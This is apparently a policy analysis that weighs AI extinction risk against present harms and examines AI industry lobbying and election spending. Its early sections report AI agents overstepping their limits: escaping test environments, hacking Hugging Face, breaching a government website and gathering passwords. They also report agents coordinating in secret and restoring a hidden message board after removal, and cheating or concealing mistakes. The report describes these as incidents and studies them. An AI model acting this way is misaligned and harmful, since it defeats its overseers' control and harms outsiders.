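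Ten days later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The companies also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 20,000 incidents came from 500,000 runs, the rate would be 4%, but nobody outside the companies knows the real total. Anthropic published a rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which is easier to interpret. The model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task.

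Some of the incidents affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic's prospectus also discloses break-ins. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both companies attacked real people and organisations while the British institute was testing them outside the developers' own laboratories.

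Developers supplied most of what the public knows about these incidents. They hold the logs and decided what to disclose, and OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood examined. The main exceptions are the British tests, Gray Swan's figures and Hugging Face's discovery of the attack. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* raised the suspicion of marketing, but that is an unlikely explanation for the July attack, because a victim exposed it before OpenAI knew what had happened.

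### Harms from AI already in use

Ordinary users report misbehaving agents too. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such reports from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 reports) severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people whose agents behave well have little reason to post, so the collection gives examples of misbehavior but can't show how often it happens.

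The worst documented harms from AI so far have come from other causes. In 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

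In these cases, people used an AI system to commit a crime, relied on it to make an unfair decision, or came to depend on it. No system escaped anyone's control. A government can justify preventing such harms by pointing to actual victims, without a theory about what future systems will do. The July attack, by contrast, is not known to have injured anyone. It matters because of what more capable agents might do, and how much it matters depends on how far such an incident is from extinction.

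### The steps from misbehaviour to extinction

If AI caused extinction through loss of control, events might go roughly as follows.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents break the rules their operators set | Strong, from independent tests and from incidents at several companies |
| Agents escape a closed environment and enter other people's systems | Real incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in British government tests |
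| Many agents coordinate and conceal their actions | The July attack, though they often got in each other's way |
| Agents keep operating while people try to shut them down | Very little |
| Agents gain so much power that people cannot stop them | None |
| Nearly everyone dies | None |

The evidence does not extend to the fourth step. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a pilot study in which METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", operating without the company's permission, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. The July attack is consistent with that conclusion. The agents restored their message board after OpenAI rebuilt the system, but the staff who rebuilt it had not understood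 what the board was for. After OpenAI identified the attackers, it shut down the main model and locked it away.

METR's study left out a slower route, in which AI systems weaken human control without openly seizing power. Most of the table also might not apply to misuse, since a person who used AI to create a plague would not need rogue agents. The biology trial is relevant to misuse, but it tested beginners working with a harmless virus.

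New evidence for the early steps should raise people's estimates of extinction risk more if they had thought those steps unlikely. Suppose a sceptic had given each of the first three steps a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones happened, and so a 12.5% chance to all three together. If the sceptic now treats all three as certain and changes nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk should rise eightfold, for example from 0.38% to about 3%. Someone who had given each step a 90% chance should raise an estimate of 3% only to about 4.1%.

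Those increases are upper limits. The agents had reduced safeguards and attacked one company, and a future system facing prepared defenders might not complete the same steps. Many sceptics already accepted the early steps and doubted the later ones, so they have little reason to change their minds.

### Early signs or security failures

Some observers see the July attack as an early sign of loss of control. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (writing as TheZvi, 2026) said it matched "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. One of those predictions is instrumental convergence, and OpenAI did report that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot".

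Others see a serious but ordinary security failure. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor who spoke to Scientific American, denied that the agent had really run amok. Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* argues that such systems are built to get around restrictions and break into servers in a hacking test, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Fried and Sabin found that many security experts believed basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

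Better security could have stopped the attack, but weak security doesn't fully explain why the agents behaved as they did. They began communicating without permission during training, weeks before the hacking tests, and other models have cheated or concealed mistakes on ordinary tasks. It also isn't very reassuring that basic controls would have worked, because one of the best-funded companies in the field didn't have them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were weak internal controls and models that improved faster than expected. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the attack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but accepts that its implications are real.

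If these incidents are mainly security failures, they should become rarer as companies improve their controls. If they are early signs of loss of control, more capable models should keep finding ways around better controls. The evidence is mixed. In September, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safety filters off, attempted forbidden attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The two tests measure different behaviour. A model might also cheat less because it recognises a test, since OpenAI's agents have reasoned about how a test would score them.

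A government can act before settling this. Even if the security explanation is right, a company's experiment harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part, and that is a good reason to require secure test environments, constant monitoring and prompt incident reports. Catastrophic risk and ordinary public safety would justify those rules. Extinction risk adds a reason to act before evidence appears for the later steps in the table, because people might not be able to respond once those steps occur.

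## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so a government that prepares for extinction may do less about wrongful fraud accusations or lost jobs. Critics have made this objection since 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI policy should rest on scientific research, and complained that too much of it comes from corporate labs or industry-funded academics.

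### The objection

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) was written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies point to future disasters as tobacco companies once asked for more research, and that this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

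This order of events suggests a link but doesn't show that one caused the other, and Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of what the executives intended. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 covers AI in hiring and lending as well as the most capable models. The Commission formally proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses in November 2025, two years after the speech, and its stated reason was to cut red tape.

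AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, makes a more careful case. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small probability by a nearly endless number of future people, because the result outweighs anything that happens to people alive today, including violations of their rights. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest on the far future, but it has much less force against Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, which gives future generations almost no role.

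Müller and Spielkamp also cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research. But they don't show that this money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labour. A foundation that wants to prevent extinction might have spent it on pandemics.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, shares the complaint about distraction, but for different reasons. Mueller's journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats the idea of a machine with general, human-like intelligence as an illusion that distorts policy. According to the project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), one mistake behind the illusion is attributing human qualities to machines. The project also worries that the myth invites too much regulation. AlgorithmWatch wants companies to face more accountability for the systems they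 already sell, so the two would redirect attention very differently.

### Three experiments on public concern

If talk of extinction distracts the public, people who have just read about it should care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

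In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms (its "capability"), how likely these harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

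| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
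| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, chance alone would make three or four of them look significant.

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It is about 5% of the scale's range, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

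Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks, which is a little too strong. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that otherwise welcomes the result.

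The experiments are good evidence against one version of the objection, that a frightening headline pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. They can't show what months of such headlines do. More importantly, participants could say they were worried about every risk at once, but a legislature has time to act on only some of them. In the few days the House had left after Coxon's post, any time it spent on superintelligence would have left less for hiring algorithms. A foundation with a fixed budget also has to choose which risks to fund work on.

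Arvind Narayanan used to argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but has since dropped the argument. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Narayanan thinks events have not borne it out, either for public opinion or for the coalitions that lobby for policy. He believes campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite their reluctance to work together. This is one observer's impression, but Narayanan opposes basing policy on extinction risk, so he had little reason to concede the point. Mowshowitz accepts that limited funding forces choices, but suspects that AI ethics has harmed AI safety instead, because the Trump administration's dislike of AI ethics has turned it against the word "safety".

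### What moves people to act

Talk of extinction may motivate the public too little to draw much attention from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times and had to choose between themes, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require.

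Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second-to-last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

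The test included only three messages about extinction, which can't represent everything someone might say about it, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. The method also ranks themes only against each other, so last place doesn't mean that the extinction messages had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this for AI. They take extinction risk seriously and want a better way to build support for reducing it, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

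The fieldwork took place in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's resignation. The alarm in Congress that followed the resignation suggests that legislators may respond to warnings that don't move most voters. If talk of extinction does displace other subjects, it is more likely to do so among legislators than among voters.

Most Americans already want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

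Americans don't trust the companies much either. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. The most direct question about self-regulation dates from August 2023, when 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by a group that campaigns for regulation. If companies talk about extinction to persuade the public that only they can be trusted with AI, they haven't succeeded.

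People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 59% of them had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

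### What policy documents and laws cover

Government documents and legislation bear more directly on this question than opinion surveys do. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. It counted how many documents mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those described specific measures against that risk. Security, reliability and failures of governance got more attention than most social, economic and environmental harms.

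The MIT AI Risk Initiative ranked the same risks across about 1,000 documents, most of them also American and federal. The five that appeared most often were security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five that appeared least often were the welfare of AI systems, dangers from interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

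The critics are right that labour and concentrated power get little attention. Expert opinion makes this neglect hard to justify, since the panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted put power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment among the five risks most likely to end in catastrophe even after precautions. But extinction hasn't taken their place. The five risks that get the most attention are mostly familiar worries about computer systems. Interacting agents, the risk that the attack on Hugging Face illustrates best, also get little attention. The MIT group suggests a more mundane explanation, that officials write most about risks for which they already have legal and technical tools.

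*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the objection more support. It scores 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). Alignment and control average 1.04, long-term and existential risks 0.67, and economic risks 0.30. Even the highest of these averages means little more than a mention. The strongest coverage of frontier risks comes from the companies' own voluntary policies. That fits the suspicion that companies prefer to discuss future dangers, but it doesn't show that any legislature dropped a labour bill to address those dangers instead.

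All of this evidence is thin. The last set of scores is one person's judgement. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents in the two larger studies, after a pilot that compared models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT group warns that the model tends to overstate coverage. The collection counts failed bills alongside enacted laws. It also mostly leaves out general laws against discrimination or monopoly, which apply to companies that use AI, so it probably makes present harms look more neglected than they are. Totals for six years can't show whether attention shifted after the extinction statement of May 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that extinction stories narrow the options governments consider, but its evidence is a close reading of three manifestos, only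 one of which is about extinction.

Recent American legislation offers evidence for both sides. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. That autumn Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and within weeks signed SB 243, which requires safeguards in companion chatbots. He also vetoed SB 7, a bill to limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. A critic could say that concern about catastrophe displaced concern for workers, but Newsom's stated objection was that the bill was too broad. There is less evidence for 2026 because Hung and colleagues' documents stop in January, long before the September alarm. A better test would count hearings, bills and grants on extinction risk and on present harms before and after such alarms.

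### Measures that both camps can support

Several measures would reduce present harms and extinction risk alike.

| Measure | Present harms it addresses | What extinction risk adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn of chatbots that encourage suicide or systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud | Early notice of AI systems that escape their operators' control |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can expose discrimination or hidden safety problems | Employees can report dangers in models that outsiders have never seen |
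| Outside testing | Testers can look for bias, privacy leaks and harmful advice to children | Testers can look for help with weapons or attempts to evade monitoring |

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of safety measures, defines whistleblower protection as covering both safety concerns and ethical violations. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that this anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

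People can agree on a measure such as incident reporting but disagree about what it should cover. If a law required reports only of incidents that could cause mass deaths, it would not have covered the Dutch benefits scandal. If it covered only harm to customers, a company would not have to report a model that tried to escape during a test. Testing requirements also depend on the harm in question. Testers need data on the people a system affects to look for bias, but they need access to unreleased models to look for loss of control.

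Some proposals divide the two camps. For example, letting only a few licensed companies train powerful models might make loss of control less likely, but it would also concentrate market power, which worries AlgorithmWatch.

The case for halting the training of more capable models depends far more on extinction risk. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, argues for a halt or strict international limits on the ground that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Some people want to slow down for other reasons. In the Ipsos poll from March 2026 that Public Citizen cites, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow, and a reader of Mowshowitz's commentary argued that a halt would give governments time to deal with nearer problems too. But a halt to training would leave every existing chatbot and fraud detector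 running and delay any medical advances that better models might bring. A government worried mainly about jobs or discrimination could instead regulate how employers and public agencies use AI, and would give up much less by doing so.

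## What lobbying records and interviews show about industry influence

Much of what officials know about AI comes from companies with a stake in the rules, often in private meetings. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), Kevin Wei held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, asking AI policy experts which channels the industry was using to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe.

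| Channel | Interviews naming it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would lose a race with China; hosting workshops on which risks matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding laboratories; supplying computing power that universities can't afford |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data; publicising selected good uses |
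| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be seen with "the cool tech CEO" |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates; speaking invitations |
| Delaying procedures | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Flooding an agency with comments |

Wei showed people a list of possible channels before asking which were most relevant, so the counts probably depend partly on the list. The counts also don't measure how much any channel changed a law.

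In these accounts, the industry mostly argued against regulation. One researcher said that executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that engineers who really understand AI aren't afraid of it. Hubinger also appeals to technical expertise, but for the opposite conclusion, so a government that deferred to "the developers" would first have to choose which ones.

Wei and colleagues call influence capture only if it produces policy that goes against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Their main fear was that the industry would secure weak rules or none. The researchers also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

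Interviews can uncover private dealings that never appear in official records, but 17 interviews is a small sample. Wei did not choose the interviewees at random and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The study covered only harmful corporate influence, so it can't show how often a company's advice improved a rule. It also predates most of the laws and nearly all of the election spending now in dispute.

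### Who advised the states

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state committees on AI. They found plenty of participation by companies and officials, but less by unions and community groups. They give a full count only for New Jersey, where 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the committee came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

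The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks and hardly considered slowing or refusing its adoption. Company influence could explain this emphasis, but so could the mandate that many of the committees had to promote economic growth or improve public services.

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research documents Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison. The reports therefore show no sign that companies were using fear of extinction to steer state policy. But most of them date from 2023 to 2025, before the alarms of 2026.

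### Federal lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

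The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic then spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, so it spent more in six months than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

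The newest lobbying figures cover July to September. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

These totals show how much companies pay for access, but not what they want. The same company may lobby on chip exports, data centres, copyright and safety testing, and the totals don't separate money spent supporting a bill from money spent opposing it. Election records show that Anthropic has spent heavily in support of regulation. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

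### The 2026 elections

Companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without formally coordinating with them. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that by late September 2026, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors.

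The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation. Its main funders include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic has given $40 million, half of it in late July, to Public First Action, part of an opposing network called Public First. The $40 million is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

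The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district and lost in June. Earle puts spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups in support of Bores at $10 million, which would mean roughly the same amount was spent against him.

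Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand and had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, so the official records may be incomplete.

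Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost in November, as did the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million. Their candidates won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

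The money may still have achieved something. Republicans did badly across the country, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. Donors often support safe candidates to get a hearing from the winner. And if the millions spent against Bores were meant to frighten other legislators, success would mean that some bills were never introduced. Bores thought the spending backfired by drawing attention to AI.

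### Lobbying in Brussels

European officials also hear mainly from industry. In 2023, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with companies or their associations, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their European interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadly exempting open-source models and raising the compute threshold, which would have left fewer models under the strictest rules.

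The argument then moved to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting from late 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, complained in April 2025 that model developers got their own workshops with these experts. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the draft.

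By the third draft, large-scale discrimination had moved from the list of risks every signatory must assess to an optional list, while loss of control stayed on the compulsory one. The change fits the complaint from critics such as AlgorithmWatch that speculative harms get priority over present ones, but its timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused it. The experts may have thought that rules on discrimination fit better in other parts of the Act.

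In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the finished code, while Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. More than 40 heads of European companies, including the head of the AI developer Mistral, had asked that month for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

### Philanthropists and people who change jobs

Foundations also try to influence AI policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave RAND, a large American research organisation, more than $15 million in 2023, much of it for work on AI. Critics object that one foundation's concern about extinction has reached officials through advisers who seem independent.

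This influence differs from a company's because the foundation has no AI product to sell. But their interests overlap, since Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study, which does not cover philanthropic influence.

Technology companies have also funded congressional fellows. One former congressional staffer told Wei that more technical expertise makes an office somewhat less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean the fellows protect their sponsors, or that they spot bad drafting. A legislature could pay for the expertise with public money to avoid the suspicion that fellows serve their sponsors.

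Moves between industry and government create similar ties. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which the evaluator METR grew, and then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Opponents of strict rules have made such moves too. Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House, and David Sacks was a technology investor before advising Trump.

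Europe's best-known case concerns Cédric O, a former French minister with a record of criticising the technology industry. He co-founded Mistral and then, according to two of Wei's interviewees, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company.

None of these moves shows that anyone traded a favour for a job, though capture can happen without such a trade. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much job moves mattered in 2024. One expected more moves once rules were in force, because companies will want the contacts of the people who write the first AI rules.

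### Are safety rules a way to shut out rivals?

Like Sacks, others charge that companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the big companies don't need to capture AI rules because they originated them.

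The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 5% from one with sales of $200 million. Exempting companies with sales under $500 million would remove the smaller company's burden, but a company just over the threshold, with sales of $600 million, would still pay about 1.7%.

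If leading developers wanted safety rules for this reason, the richest of them should support the rules, since they have the most to protect. They should resist exemptions for small firms and prefer duties that newcomers can't afford. They should also be less keen on rules that mainly restrict themselves. The record on the main American proposals looks like this:

| Company | Asked for | Opposed | What happened |
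|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 in California; a federal testing law; export controls | A ten-year block on state AI laws; parts of SB 1047 | SB 53 passed and the block failed. Legislators softened SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it |
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models (2023); federal relief from state AI laws (2025) | SB 1047 | Congress passed no licensing law. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
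| Google and Meta | One set of federal rules in place of many state ones | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Congress has not replaced the state laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law that overrides state AI rules | SB 1047 and other state rules on AI development | As for Google and Meta |

Most of this evidence contradicts the charge. Google and Meta are among the world's richest companies and could easily afford to comply, yet they fought the bill that should have protected them. Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades, although some, such as Amazon, have used existing law to their advantage. Ball does not favor a central AI regulator and later worked in Trump's White House. The larger concern in the paper is that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would lobby such a regulator to protect their own work from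 AI.

OpenAI's 2023 request for licensing is the best evidence for the charge, because licensing is a well-known barrier to entry. But the company also said that only highly capable models should need a licence, and in 2024 it opposed a much milder state bill. It may have wanted protection and then decided that regulation would burden it too much, or it may have expected that no licensing law would pass.

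Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. It supports exemptions for small firms, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. On SB 1047, it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and most penalties for conduct that hadn't yet caused harm. Both changes would also have eased the rules for its competitors and left the government with less power over all of these companies. This looks more like an attempt to get rules Anthropic could accept than an attempt to exclude competitors.

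One of Wei's interviewees suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to pay for them too. Exemptions for startups don't remove this motive, because the competitors in question are other large companies. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and test results, so a law requiring them would cost it little. It might support such a law to burden competitors or because it sincerely believes every company should do the same, and its lobbying would look the same either way. The European code allows one small test of the first motive. If the aim were to burden less careful rivals, those rivals should have objected most to the code's safety chapter, but it was the only chapter xAI signed.

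Only three of the 17 people or groups Wei interviewed discussed using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said developers had yet to make money from their products, which is no longer true. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about the frontier, but not about smaller companies that adapt existing models.

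Exemptions can also shrink. Ball warns that a threshold that covers only frontier models today will eventually cover ordinary ones. Suppose a rule applies to training runs above a size that costs $100 million today, and the price of computation halves every two years. In eight years, a run of that size would cost about $6 million, which many startups could afford. A threshold based on revenue wouldn't drift this way. If a leading developer fought to keep a compute threshold after small companies had begun to cross it, that would be evidence for the charge.

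The record so far gives more support to the worry most of Wei's interviewees had, that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Companies that wanted this outcome have outspent those that wanted more regulation, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic's influence on the terms of regulation also deserves scrutiny, because a company can support a law and still weaken the parts that would restrict it.

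### The antitrust suit

AI companies could restrict competition without any law by privately agreeing to slow down. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that public calls for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The filing doesn't show that any agreement existed. The suit was less than three months old in early December, and antitrust cases usually take longer than that to reach even a first ruling on whether they can proceed.

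American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, but not companies that agree among themselves to hold back their products. Executives can make similar public statements without agreeing to anything, which makes it harder for the subscribers to show such an agreement. But the companies can't easily describe all of those statements as requests to the government, because some were addressed to other developers as well as to Congress.

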